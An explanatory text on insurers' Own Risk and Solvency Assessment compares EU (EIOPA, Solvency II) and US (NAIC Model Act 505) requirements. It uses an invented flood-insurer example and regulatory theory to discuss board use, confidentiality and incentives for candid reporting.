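EIOPA expects four documents: the policy, a record of each ORSA, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. One text may serve as both reports if it suits both readers. The record is the most demanding, because it must be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the assessment. It should justify the assumptions and the confidence level, give reasons and timings for any planned action, and describe how the board challenged the work. In 2012, EIOPA described the record's purpose as an "audit trail" from which a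 knowledgeable third party could reconstruct the inputs, the assumptions and the steps that led to the result. An audit trail works better for a calculation than for a decision, because an outsider can rerun the flood model but can't tell from its inputs whether the directors cared about the result.

Guideline 13 says the results should affect at least capital management, business planning, and the development and design of products. A life insurer might find, for example, that a long period of low interest rates would exhaust its own funds. It could then pay a smaller dividend, plan to sell fewer savings policies, or redesign those policies to guarantee a lower return. Once the board has approved the results, the insurer should also pass them to the relevant staff. EIOPA wants this information to be detailed enough for the staff to take any necessary follow-up action.

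Under the 2015 explanatory text, an insurer should use the ORSA to consider any major decision that may materially affect its risks or own funds before making that decision. It need only work out how the last result would change, not repeat the whole assessment. This rule comes closer to a real use test than anything else EIOPA wrote about the board, because the dates on documents can show whether the assessment came before the decision.

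This rule has modest legal force, however. Both it and the expectation of a record of the board's challenge appear only in the explanatory text, not in the guidelines themselves. National supervisors must make every effort to comply with the guidelines, but they can declare that they don't intend to and give their reasons. Even so, insurers complained during the consultation that the documentation requirements went beyond EU law. EIOPA replied that documentation is a central part of good governance and that insurers should not treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise. It added that an insurer does not comply by only producing a report or filling in templates. This reply doesn't help a supervisor recognise when an insurer has done no more than fill in a template well.

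### One decision from start to finish

The invented home insurer from the worked example shows how a board could use the ORSA. Under its growth plan, the insurer would have own funds of €160 million in year three against its own need of €165 million. Suppose the risk managers bring this result to the board before it approves the plan.

The directors first ask what drives the shortfall, and the managers point to the new customers in the valley and the uncertain correlation. One director asks for a second run with a lower correlation, and the shortfall nearly disappears. Another asks what would happen if a flood came in year two, before the new policies had earned much. A third asks whether the insurer could raise capital after such a flood. EIOPA expects insurers to consider this, including the possibility that competitors will be looking for capital at the same time.

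The board then has four main options.

- **Slower growth.** If own funds and own need both change in proportion to growth, the insurer has to cut its planned growth by a third to close the gap. If own funds reach €160 million anyway, because most of the profit comes from existing customers, a cut of a fifth is enough.
- **Reinsurance.** Suppose that extra flood cover costs €1.5 million a year and reduces the insurer's own need by €12 million. After three years, own funds would be €155.5 million and own need €153 million, leaving €2.5 million to spare. The insurer would still depend on being able to renew the cover at a reasonable price after a flood.
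- **More capital.** The insurer could hold back €5 million of dividends over the three years, or raise money from investors before it needs it.
- **A changed risk limit.** The board could tighten a limit, for example by capping the value of the houses it insures near the river, so that growth has to come from elsewhere. It could also loosen one. If it decided that own funds need only cover 95% of the insurer's own need, the requirement in year three would fall to €156.75 million and the plan would pass.

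Loosening the limit is the cheapest option and the most suspicious, because the insurer would carry the same risk as before. It may still be reasonable, for instance if the board set the old limit when the firm was weaker. But the board should then be able to explain why it did not change the limit before it saw the result. EIOPA also gives major amendments to risk limits as an example of a change that can require a new ORSA.

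Suppose the board chooses reinsurance and decides to stop selling new policies in the valley if the cover becomes too expensive. It also raises prices for the houses closest to the river, because the new customers there cause the extra cost. The assessment has now affected the capital plan, the business plan and the product.

In a second version of the story, the board approves the growth plan in January and signs contracts with the estate agents who will sell the policies. The risk managers find the shortfall in April. They know that nobody wants to reopen the plan, so they use the lower correlation, add a small saving elsewhere and report that the plan stays within the insurer's limits. The board approves the report in June. This report could be as long and well written as the first one, and the lower correlation might even be defensible, but other documents would show the difference.

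| Document | The ORSA changed the plan | The ORSA followed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | A dated draft without the reinsurance, then a final version with it | One version, older than the assessment |
| ORSA record | The first result, with the shortfall, and the extra runs that directors requested | Only the final result |
| Board minutes | The questions, the answers and the options that the board rejected | The approval and a note that a discussion took place |
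| Later documents | A reinsurance contract, a new budget and new price lists | Nothing that differs from the January plan |

The dated draft and the reinsurance contract are the best evidence that the insurer used the assessment. The draft shows what the insurer would have done without it. The contract cost money and involved another company, so the insurer is unlikely to have signed it just to impress a supervisor.

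### Why use is hard to prove

Even these records can mislead. The insurer may have wanted more reinsurance because prices had fallen, and cited the ORSA because doing so sounded responsible. Managers who know that supervisors look for changed plans could also submit an exaggerated growth target, so that the board can visibly reduce it to the figure the managers wanted all along.

Minutes are even weaker evidence. EIOPA expects a record of the board's challenge, so insurers will produce one, knowing that a supervisor may read it. Siri (2017), in *Corporate Governance of Insurance Firms After Solvency II*, a legal study of the Directive's governance rules, recommends that boards keep clearly traceable minutes of their remarks on the ORSA as evidence of their involvement. This is sensible advice for an involved board, but such minutes do not prove involvement, since an uninvolved board can produce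 them too.

A banking case that Siri discusses shows how little minutes can reveal. In 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) joined in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. According to the minutes, the chief executive warned the board that the deal would be hard to carry out. A supervisor who read only this might have concluded that the directors had understood and weighed the risks. The FSA investigated after RBS collapsed and found no evidence that the board had analysed the risks to capital and liquidity in any depth. Interviewees told the investigators that no director had ever proposed abandoning the deal. The investigators knew that RBS had collapsed, and such hindsight makes any board look careless, but they also needed the interviews to learn what the minutes had left out.

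Conversely, a board can use its ORSA well without any visible effect on its decisions, as when the assessment confirms a sound plan. Managers who know the board's limits may also drop a plan that would breach them before any director sees it. The firm that takes its ORSA most seriously could therefore have the fewest changed decisions on record.

A board can partly solve this by deciding in advance what it would do with a bad result. It could record, before the staff begin the assessment, that it will not approve the growth plan unless own funds cover the insurer's own need in every year. If the plan then meets that condition, the result is at least evidence that the plan passed a test it could have failed. The commitment is worth less if the board already has a good idea of the result, or if it waives the condition whenever a plan fails.

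A supervisor could also start from the insurer's decisions instead of its ORSA report. It might pick the three largest decisions of the past year, such as an acquisition, a new product and a dividend, and ask for the papers the directors saw at the time. If none contains an estimate of the effect on the insurer's own capital need, the board probably did not use the ORSA, however good the report is. This takes more of the supervisor's time than reading a report, and it brings the supervisor close to judging the insurer's strategy. Siri cites the legal scholar Meinrad Dreher, who argues that supervisors should review ORSAs with restraint so that managers remain solely responsible for managing the firm.

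### Whether boards can own technical work

All of this assumes that directors can question work they could not have done themselves. Siri doubts that the law has struck the right balance, arguing that Solvency II extends the board's duties far beyond its traditional role of monitoring the chief executive and assessing the overall direction of the business. Insurance is so technical that experienced directors from other industries may struggle to follow it. Even well-qualified boards depend on managers for information, and Siri warns them to resist "informational capture", in which they see the firm only as its managers present it.

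EIOPA's advisory Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group had raised similar objections in 2012. It wanted the explanatory text to say that the board acts "with the support of the risk management function". EIOPA refused to add the words because it wanted to stress the board's own responsibility. But the same document says that a proper assessment needs input from across the firm, so directors did not have to do the work alone.

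The group also objected to boards instructing managers on what to do if certain risks materialise, and suggested that boards should only challenge managers about their plans. EIOPA had the better argument. An insurer often assumes in its calculations that it would react to a crisis, for example by cutting its dividend or selling shares, which makes its capital need look smaller. If the board has never agreed to these measures, the insurer is relying on actions that may not happen. A risk manager can't promise that the board will cut the dividend, so the board has to decide this part of the ORSA itself.

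EIOPA's reply on expertise was less convincing. It accepted that an active role requires a certain level of knowledge, but said that boards should already have the qualifications to manage an insurer soundly, including enough knowledge to understand the core information in the ORSA. This follows from the Directive, which requires the people who run an insurer to have adequate qualifications and experience. But EIOPA offered no evidence that boards actually have this knowledge, and it responded "Noted" to the stakeholder group's comment that many firms that use the standard formula do not fully understand its mathematics.

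The disagreement is partly about how much a director needs to understand. According to Siri, EIOPA's governance guidelines require the board as a whole to know about insurance and financial markets, business strategy, governance, financial and actuarial analysis, and regulation, but do not expect every director to have the same technical knowledge. Siri also quotes Andrew Bailey, then the head of the UK's insurance supervisor, on non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't manage the firm. Bailey said in 2015 that they need a general understanding of a model but not of its technical details. In his view, they should know where it works well, when it is likely to break down, and which assumptions drive the result, and executives are responsible for explaining this simply.

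This standard is realistic for the flood insurer. Few directors could estimate a correlation of 0.53, but any of them could ask why the managers expect flood claims and investment losses to occur at the same time. They could understand the answer, that the insurer owns commercial buildings in the same valley, without any mathematics. A director who knows the area might improve the estimate by pointing out that half of those buildings stand on a hill.

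But directors can only question the assumptions they are shown. If the risk managers had kept the standard formula's correlation of 0.25 without mentioning it, probably nobody on the board would have asked about it. The board's ownership therefore depends on staff being willing to show it the assumptions they are least sure of. The Directive helps boards somewhat by requiring an internal audit function that is independent of the business and an actuarial function that contributes to the ORSA. Directors can compare what the auditors and actuaries tell them with what the risk managers say, although all three groups may work for the same chief executive.

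EIOPA also expects at least one director to oversee risk management on the board's behalf. Siri sees problems with choosing either an executive, who would be checking a strategy he or she helps to carry out, or a non-executive, who would take on a special role with unclear liability and pay. Siri prefers a committee of non-executives who can support one another. This would probably lead to better questions, but the other directors might then leave risk management to the committee, even though the whole board still has to decide on the growth plan.

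The same difficulty is greater with consultants, because they take much of their knowledge with them when they leave. The law allows insurers to use outside experts, but an insurer remains fully responsible for any work it outsources, and buying a model from another company does not exempt it from the use test. Even so, being legally responsible for the work doesn't mean that the board understands it. A practical check is to ask the insurer, some months after the consultants have left, to change one important assumption and explain the new result. If it needs the consultants' help to do this, it probably hasn't used the assessment in its decisions since they left.

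## How the United States version works

US law requires less of an insurer's board than EU law does, and more of one senior executive, who must sign a statement about the firm's risk management. It also takes effect differently, because the states regulate insurance and the NAIC cannot impose an ORSA itself. The NAIC drafts model laws, and each state legislature decides whether to enact them and with what changes.

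### From model act to state law

The NAIC adopted its ORSA Guidance Manual, which describes what insurers should report, in March 2012. Six months later it adopted the *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), also known as Model Act 505, which gives the manual its force. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012), the NAIC believed that the act would satisfy insurers' concerns about confidentiality and make US regulation equivalent to Solvency II, so better risk management was not its only motive. Whittaker's *US Orsa marches* reported doubts at the time about whether the states would apply the duty uniformly and what regulators would do with the reports.

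The first states enacted their versions of the act in 2013, and insurers filed the first reports in 2015. Other states followed in different years, which later gave researchers a natural experiment. The NAIC could not force the slower states to act, but it could threaten their accreditation. It accredits state insurance departments that meet its standards, and other states rely on an accredited department's supervision instead of examining the same insurer again. The act became an accreditation standard in 2017, and NAMIC's *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* gives 1 January 2018 as the deadline for all states. The NAIC now estimates that insurers file about 300 reports a year, roughly 200 on groups and 100 on single insurers.

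State legislatures do not have to vote again when the NAIC changes the manual, because the act refers to the manual "as amended from time to time". Each change takes effect on 1 January of the year after the NAIC adopts it. This lets regulators correct unclear instructions quickly, and also ask insurers for more.

### What Model Act 505 requires

Section 3 of the act requires an insurer to maintain a risk management framework for identifying, assessing, monitoring, managing and reporting its material risks. Section 4 requires an ORSA at least once a year and whenever the insurer's risk profile changes significantly. The assessment must cover the risks of the current business plan and whether the insurer has enough capital to support them. A group can meet both duties on behalf of its insurers, so a subsidiary may not have its own assessment.

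Under Section 5, a group's insurers send an ORSA Summary Report every year to the lead state, whose regulator coordinates the group's supervision. Any other state where one of the insurers has its legal home can also request a report, at most once a year. The insurer may combine several reports, or reuse one it wrote for a foreign supervisor, if the information is comparable and in English. A European group can therefore submit its Solvency II assessment.

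Section 6 exempts an insurer only if it collects less than $500 million in annual premiums and its group collects less than $1 billion. Both figures include international business and reinsurance sold to companies outside the group, but exclude premiums reinsured with the federal crop and flood programmes. An insurer collecting $300 million in a group that collects $700 million is exempt. If the group collected $2 billion instead, its reports would have to cover every insurer in the group. An insurer collecting $600 million in a group that collects $800 million must report, but only on itself.

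Premium is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to risk. A life insurer that has stopped selling policies may collect very little and still owe benefits for decades. A fast-growing insurer may not have to report right away, because insurers get time to comply after they cross a threshold. In the manual's example, a company that crossed it at the end of 2026 could file its first report as late as the end of 2028. The act lets the commissioner, the head of a state's insurance department, demand an ORSA from an exempt insurer because of unusual circumstances or signs of financial trouble, but the commissioner has to notice the problem without the help of an ORSA. A large insurer can also ask for a waiver.

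Section 7 requires the report's contents to follow the manual and the insurer to keep supporting documents for examiners. Section 8 makes the report confidential. Section 9 contains the act's only penalty, a fine for each day that an insurer files late without just cause, up to a maximum. The model leaves both amounts blank for the states to fill in. The section does not penalize an insurer that files a careless report on time, although its regulator may have powers under other laws.

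### The three parts of the Summary Report

The edition of the Guidance Manual in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026) divides the report into three sections. The first describes the insurer's ERM framework: who is responsible for which risks, how it identifies and ranks them, how much risk it accepts, how it controls them, and who receives the results. The insurer should also explain its business strategy and how it tracks changes in its risks.

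The second section assesses each material risk under normal and stressed conditions. The manual prescribes no standard set of stress tests because every insurer's risks differ. Insurers have found this section confusing, and Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, drafted an explanation in 2026. An insurer that simulates its losses can take the normal and stressed values from the results. Suppose it has recorded $500 million for future claims, the average of its simulations, and claims exceed $580 million in 5% of them. The normal value is $500 million, and the stress would reduce the insurer's surplus (the American term for assets minus liabilities) by $80 million. An insurer without such a model can write down perhaps ten scenarios for the next twelve months, say which is most likely, and estimate the loss of surplus in each.

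In the third section, the insurer compares the capital it has with the capital its risks require, for the group today and over the period of its business plan. It chooses the valuation method, the time horizon, the level of safety and the way it combines risks, and must describe each choice. A group must avoid counting the same capital twice, which can happen when a parent invests in a subsidiary and both count the money as their own capital. It must also consider whether spare capital in one company could be moved to another that needed it.

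The forward-looking part is called the prospective solvency assessment. If the projections show a shortage, the insurer should describe what it has done or will do about it, such as raising capital or changing the plan. In this part, the invented flood insurer would report its €5 million shortfall in year three and the reinsurance it intends to buy. The manual describes the insurer's own figure as the capital the group needs to achieve its business objectives. As in the EU, this figure is not a legal minimum.

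### The signature, the board and the lead state

The chief risk officer, or another executive who oversees risk management, must sign the report. The executive attests, to the best of their knowledge and belief, that the insurer applies the risk management process the report describes and that the board or one of its committees has received a copy. The executive does not attest that the figures are accurate, that any director has read the report, or that the assessment influenced any decision.

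In July 2026 NAMIC, the lobby for mutual insurers, asked the NAIC to change "has been provided" to "is being provided", because insurers may have to file before their boards have approved the report. NAIC staff replied that the Model Act already covered giving the report to the board. The request suggests that some insurers' board schedules do not fit the regulator's deadline, which is awkward because the board is supposed to use the assessment.

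The manual also says the report should be consistent with what the insurer tells its senior management or board about risk, which gives examiners a better check. The board can receive a less detailed document, but an examiner who asks for both can see whether they agree about the insurer's risks. If the regulator's version lists a serious cyber risk that the directors never heard about, the insurer probably wrote that version for the regulator rather than for its own use.

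The lead state's regulator uses the report to decide how soon and how closely to examine the insurer. The regulator can ask for the underlying policies and calculations, and a company whose framework suits its risks may face a lighter review. This rewards good risk management, but an insurer could also get a lighter review by describing its risk management well, so the benefit depends on examiners checking that the framework in the report exists.

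Regulators can also suggest how severe a stress in the assessment should be or which assumptions to use, and may even specify parameters for the software that simulates interest rates and markets. This could benefit an insurer that had planned a mild test, though the assessment would then reflect less of the insurer's own judgement.

### The revision due in December 2026

The NAIC is revising the manual and normally publishes the new edition around 15 December. It began with a survey that closed in November 2025 and drew 25 responses from insurers, trade bodies, regulators and its own staff. The NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026) reproduces many of the answers without names, and they disagree about how much detail an ORSA should contain. One respondent, who reviews filings, said that some insurers had cut significant information because the manual asked for a "high-level summary".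 Another had seen risk descriptions that said only "interest rate risk". An insurer objected that regulators wanted detailed breakdowns that it never used in managing its risks, and said that this was eroding the "Own" in ORSA.

Both complaints are reasonable. A regulator can't judge an assessment from three words, but figures an insurer produces only for its regulator don't show how it runs its business.

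The same conflict arose over the most important change. Regulators wanted insurers to show how much capital they allocate to each material risk, now and over the business plan. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) replied that its members usually plan for total capital and would have to invent an allocation for the report. NAMIC objected on similar grounds and wanted the summary to be optional.

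The flood insurer's SCR shows what the ACLI was worried about. Diversification reduced its two risks, of €75 million and €50 million, to a total of €100 million. One common method gives each risk half of the term that they share in the formula:

$$\frac{75^2 + 0.25 \times 75 \times 50}{100} \approx 65.6, \qquad \frac{50^2 + 0.25 \times 75 \times 50}{100} \approx 34.4.$$

Another divides the €100 million in proportion to the two separate figures, giving €60 million and €40 million. Neither answer is wrong, so a regulator could easily overinterpret the difference.

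The regulators dropped the word "allocated", but under the revised text an insurer should still summarise how each material risk contributes to its overall capital calculation. This appears to let the flood insurer report €75 million, €50 million and a €25 million diversification credit without dividing the credit between the risks. Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, who co-chairs the NAIC's ORSA subgroup, argued that capital exists to absorb losses, so regulators need to know which risks are using it up. His argument is the stronger one, at least for insurers whose plans change their mix of risks. An insurer that knew only its total would struggle to decide which risk to reduce when the total became too high. The ACLI welcomed the edits but still had concerns about the language.

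Other, smaller changes to the manual will set out the core questions a report should answer and distinguish general controls from those on particular risks. Under the new wording, insurers should meet any filing date their state has set, and should preferably file early enough in the year for regulators to review the report alongside other information on the group. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, preferred the existing flexibility because it lets insurers file when they finish their annual planning. That reason favours flexibility, since an insurer is more likely to use an assessment it makes while still planning.

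The revision names the NAIC's Group Capital Calculation, which adds up capital across a group's companies, as an appropriate way for large international groups to report regulatory capital. The idea came from a review of US group supervision, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). The previous edition (NAIC, 2025) mostly clarified who must file and what a group's report should include.

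Some insurers already give regulators a copy of their ORSA report with changes tracked from the previous year. The IAIS recommends this as a remedy for recycled text, and state analysts said in the survey that it made their reviews more efficient. Yet the ACLI and NAMIC asked the NAIC to delete a remark in the draft that only mentioned the practice. The ACLI feared that reviewers would focus on trivial edits. That is possible, but a reviewer without the tracked copy might not notice that important passages had not changed in five years.

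The two NAIC groups responsible for the manual approved the revision unanimously on 23 July 2026, and their parent committee approved it on 14 August. NAIC members then had ten days to comment before the changes would count as adopted. Under the Model Act, changes adopted in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027. The NAIC has left harder questions to drafting groups that were due to start in September. These include a common filing date, how to treat dividends in a stress test, and whether insurers should rate the maturity of their own frameworks.

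### How the US act compares with Article 45

Both laws leave the method to the insurer, but Article 45 does more to make the insurer form its own view. It requires an EU insurer to assess how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind its SCR. The Model Act has no equivalent duty to question risk-based capital (RBC), the US formula for minimum capital, and the manual lists a percentage of RBC among the standards an insurer may choose for its own assessment. Lederer wrote that many companies do use RBC, although the formula does not show the range of scenarios they might face. As she suggested, such an insurer could still learn something by calculating its RBC under stress. But it would break no explicit rule by only projecting the formula forward, as an EU insurer making little effort might do with the SCR.

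The EU is also specifying more of the risks that insurers must examine, while the Model Act leaves that choice to insurers. Individual states can add their own requirements. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reported in November that California will require insurers to assess how climate change, artificial intelligence and cyber threats could affect their finances.

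Article 45(4) legally requires insurers to use the assessment in their decisions, but the Model Act has no such provision. Its manual says that insurers should integrate their capital assessment into "management and decision-making culture" and tie it closely to business planning. The act gives this guidance some weight by requiring a process comparable to the manual's, but a regulator would find a breach harder to prove. The signed attestation, which Article 45 does not require, partly makes up for this, because an executive may hesitate to certify falsely that the insurer applies its risk management process.

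The US and European versions differ most on the role of the board. EIOPA expects directors to steer the assessment, challenge it and approve the results, whereas Model Act 505 requires only that the board or a committee receive the report. The manual sets a higher standard for large international groups, whose boards should approve the risk management strategy. Under the Act's lighter requirement, US insurers may write fewer minutes just to prove that their directors were involved.

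The Model Act has no counterpart to the EU's capital add-on. A US regulator can ask questions, examine the firm more closely and use the report in regulatory or legal action, but can order a remedy only under other state laws. This may make US insurers less afraid to admit that they need more capital than the formula requires. It also gives regulators fewer ways to act on such an admission before those other laws apply.

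### The argument over confidentiality

The Model Act gives the report much stronger protection than ordinary business secrets receive. The public cannot get it from the regulator through freedom-of-information laws, and people who sue the insurer cannot get it from the regulator or use the regulator's copy as evidence. Officials may not testify about it in private lawsuits. A commissioner can share it with other regulators, the NAIC and consultants if they agree in writing to keep it secret, but sharing it with a consultant also requires the insurer's written consent.

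The act's stated reason for this secrecy is that the report contains trade secrets and business plans whose disclosure could harm the insurer. Insurers also argue that secrecy lets them write candidly. If the flood insurer wrote in a public report that its prices near the river were too low, a competitor could exploit the information, and a nervous customer might cancel a policy. If it reported a weakness in its claims handling, someone suing over a refused claim would want to quote the report in court. Managers who expected this would ask their lawyers to remove anything that could be used against the insurer.

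This is a good argument against publishing whole reports, but secrecy can't guarantee candour. The regulator still reads the report and may use it against the insurer. The act protects documents held by regulators, the NAIC and consultants, but it doesn't expressly mention the insurer's own copies. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell managers to be careful what they write.

Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny. Analysts and customers cannot compare an insurer's forecasts with what later happened, and researchers cannot count how many reports repeat the previous year's text. Outsiders also cannot tell whether regulators read the reports carefully. The NAIC arranged for fellow regulators to evaluate six states' ORSA reviews in August 2026, a useful check, but it planned to share the resulting advice on good practice only with regulators. The act also forbids the NAIC and consultants to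 keep the information in a permanent database after finishing an analysis. This protects insurers from a database breach, but it makes it harder for the NAIC to learn from ten years of forecasts which kinds of assessment proved accurate.

In July 2026 the NAIC's Financial Condition Committee loosened a broad ban on insurers publishing their risk-based capital (RBC) figures, allowing some disclosures to investors, policyholders and others if the insurer explains the figures' limits, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Revises RBC Preamble* (2026). One reason to keep ORSAs confidential is that an insurer can leave an embarrassing risk out of its own assessment, whereas it has to calculate its RBC whatever it thinks of the result. Regulators could still publish anonymous findings, such as the share of insurers whose own capital figure differs from the formula's or the share that changed a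 plan after a stress test. Without revealing any company's secrets, these findings would help outsiders judge whether insurers take the exercise seriously.

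## Why required self-assessment might work or decay

Governments have also required firms in several other industries to assess their own risks. US food processors must find the points where contamination could enter their products, chemical plants must work out how an accident could start, and manufacturers in some states must plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which draws its cases from these industries, gave the approach its name. The term means law that requires firms to analyse and plan for their own risks instead of prescribing actions or results. An ORSA fits this definition, and the arguments about whether such laws work apply to it too.

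### The case for making firms plan

A regulator that wants safer firms usually either tells them what equipment to use or limits the harm they may cause. According to Coglianese and Lazer, prescribing equipment works best when firms are alike, and limits on harm work only if the regulator can measure the harm cheaply. They think the case for required planning is strongest when neither condition holds.

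Insurance comes close to this. Insurers sell different products to different customers, and the harm, an insurer that cannot pay its claims, is too rare to measure well. A supervisor of 100 insurers that all exactly met the SCR's 99.5% standard would expect one of them to lose more than its SCR about every two years. If the true risk were twice as high, the supervisor would probably need more than a decade of results to notice. The insurers' own staff can identify some risks without waiting for results, for example by looking up which customers live beside a river.

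Required analysis may also reveal improvements that managers want to make once they know about them. Coglianese and Lazer treat this as two decisions. Let $C_p$ be the cost of planning and $M$ the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only by planning. Without any law, the firm plans if

$$E(M) > C_p,$$

and then carries out the plan if $M$ turns out to be positive. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a process worth 1 million dollars, so its expected gain is 100,000 dollars. If planning costs 150,000 dollars, the firm won't look. Force ten such firms to plan, and on average one of them finds the process and gladly adopts it.

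But the other nine have each spent 150,000 dollars and gained nothing, so the ten together are worse off by half a million. The law therefore needs another justification. The public may gain from what the firms discover, or managers may underestimate how much there is to find. Coglianese and Lazer mention the second possibility, arguing that managers tend to settle for good enough and that a legal duty makes them pay attention to something they had left alone.

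Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had proposed a stricter arrangement, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes its own rules and the government approves them. The firm's compliance staff enforce the rules and must tell the government if managers overrule them. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite expected managers to respect rules that they had written to suit their own business. They also expected cooperation to last only while the regulator could credibly turn to harsher measures against firms that abused it.

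The ORSA lacks many of these features. No supervisor has to approve an insurer's risk limits before they take effect, and an insurer commits no offence merely by exceeding one of its own limits. The British ICA, in which the FSA responded to each assessment with its own capital figure, was closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

### When a duty to plan is enough

Requiring a firm to plan is enough only if the firm will want to carry out the plan. If the plan would benefit the public but cost the firm money, the regulator also has to make the firm carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer think most regulated firms probably lack sufficient reason both to plan and to act.

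ORSA laws enforce the analysis much more firmly than any action based on it, so they rely heavily on insurers wanting to act on what they learn. This is realistic for prices, because if the flood insurer discovers that it charges too little near the river, its shareholders are losing money and will want it to stop. Raising capital is a less realistic hope. Shareholders pay for extra capital every year, but if the insurer fails they can lose only what they invested, and customers bear much of the remaining loss. In theory, an ORSA should therefore change prices and reinsurance more readily than it raises capital. The difference should be smaller in a mutual insurer, because its customers own it.

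Enforcing the action can also discourage firms from planning. Coglianese and Lazer extend their example by adding a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then force the firm to take at a cost of 2 million dollars. This turns the expected gain of 100,000 dollars into an expected loss of the same amount, and the firm would prefer not to plan even if planning were free. Insurers would likewise have a reason to investigate less if a supervisor always acted on what they discovered.

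### How self-assessment could become a ritual

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders see them as signs of good management, whether or not those structures help with the work. When following a structure closely would disrupt the work, the organisation keeps the structure but works as usual. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

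For an ORSA, decoupling predicts that insurers with very different risks will have similar committees, policies and report headings, while the people who set prices carry on as before. It also predicts that nobody will check very closely, because both the insurer and its supervisor want the insurer to look well managed, and a close inspection could embarrass them.

Michael Power, who studies accounting, made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often reassure the public by checking that a firm has a system of controls, so firms build systems that are easy to check, and the quality of the underlying work gets less attention. After the financial crisis, he argued in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that firms using ERM had learned to document their processes and state their appetite for risk as if it were a single known quantity, but had learned little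 about how their risks depended on those of other firms.

If Power is right, ORSA reports will be strongest where a reader can trace each step and weakest on dangers that arise from firms' combined behaviour, such as many insurers selling the same bonds at once. EU legislators partly acknowledged this weakness when they added macroprudential analysis to the ORSA, but insurers can document that analysis as thoroughly as any other and still ignore it.

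The legal scholar Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), was more suspicious of firms' motives. She examined US laws that reduce a company's liability for misconduct if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its liability at little expense. Honest companies also spend more on compliance, because an employee of any large firm will eventually break a rule, and a firm without the usual programme then faces a harsher penalty.

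Krawiec argued that growing evidence showed such programmes failing to deter misconduct. She did not claim that every form of shared regulation must fail, and she thought most managers were sincere. Her argument also only partly fits the ORSA, because a good report does not reduce an insurer's SCR. The reward for pretending is smaller, perhaps a lighter examination in the United States or fewer awkward questions in Europe. Where such rewards exist, she would expect insurers to spend on whatever examiners can see.

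The critics' arguments imply different remedies. Krawiec's dishonest company knows its programme is empty, so a large enough penalty might deter it. The people in Power's account may sincerely believe they are managing risk. Threatening them with penalties would probably make them keep more records, the habit Power was criticising.

### A small model of candour

Coglianese and Lazer noticed that a regulator who requires firms to plan for hazards needs their expertise most for the ones an inspector would never spot, but firms can also leave those out most easily. An insurer's estimate of its own capital need has the same problem.

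The invented flood insurer has an SCR of €100 million, but its managers believe it needs €140 million. They can report €140 million to the supervisor, or report €100 million and say that the standard formula suits the insurer. The figures that follow are also invented.

If the insurer reports €140 million, there is a probability $q$ that the supervisor turns the extra €40 million into a demand. The insurer would then raise €40 million to keep its present margin over the legal minimum. At a net cost of 5% a year for three years, the demand costs it $D$ = €6 million. There is also a probability $r$ that the report reaches a competitor or someone suing the insurer, at a cost of $L$ = €10 million. Honesty brings a benefit of $B$ = €0.5 million, because the supervisor trusts the insurer more and the staff need not maintain two sets of figures. If the insurer understates its need, it runs a risk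 $d$ that the supervisor finds out and imposes a penalty $F$. Understatement pays when

$$qD + rL > B + dF.$$

With no protection, no penalty, a 40% chance of a demand and a 5% chance of a leak, honesty costs the insurer an expected €2.9 million (€2.4 million plus €0.5 million) and brings a benefit of €0.5 million. The insurer therefore gains €2.4 million by understating.

Three rules could change this. A ban on using the ORSA to set capital requirements, such as Article 45(7), might cut the chance of a demand from 40% to 10%, but not to zero, because the supervisor could still impose a capital add-on. Confidentiality might cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. A €3 million penalty for concealment, with a 10% chance of discovery, would add €0.3 million to the expected cost of understating.

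| Rules in force | Expected cost of honesty (€m) | Benefit of honesty plus expected penalty for understating (€m) | Gain from understating (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Ban only | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality only | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Penalty only | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Ban and confidentiality | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

With these numbers, the insurer reports honestly only under all three rules. A penalty alone could be enough to make it report honestly, but the penalty would have to exceed €24 million. With the ban and confidentiality in place, anything above €2 million is enough. Confidentiality alone reduces the expected cost of honesty much less than the ban does, because the supervisor, the reader the insurer fears most, still gets the report. But for an insurer that feared a €100 million lawsuit, confidentiality would cut that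 cost by €4 million, more than the ban does.

Managers usually face a subtler choice than the one between €140 million and €100 million. They could defend using a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.53, and also combining the flood charge with the other claims before taking the square root. Together these choices lower the insurer's own need to about €130 million. A penalty for concealment would hardly deter this, since nobody has concealed anything. The smaller figure would cut a possible demand from €40 million to €30 million, which would save the insurer €0.6 million in expected costs without the ban but only €0.15 million with it. The ban therefore discourages convenient assumptions more than a penalty does.

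Managers can also choose not to study where their customers live, so that they have no €140 million figure to hide. A penalty for concealment makes this choice more attractive, for the same reason that forced action discouraged planning in Coglianese and Lazer's example. A supervisor that penalises concealment therefore has to penalise careless analysis as well.

Supervisors who expect understatement can make it worse. The FSA added about 13% in total to the figures from British general insurers. It reviewed each firm separately, but suppose a supervisor added 13% to every figure automatically. An insurer that honestly reported the €140 million it thought right would face a requirement of €158 million. It could bring the requirement back to €140 million by reporting €124 million, so insurers would soon learn to report the lower number.

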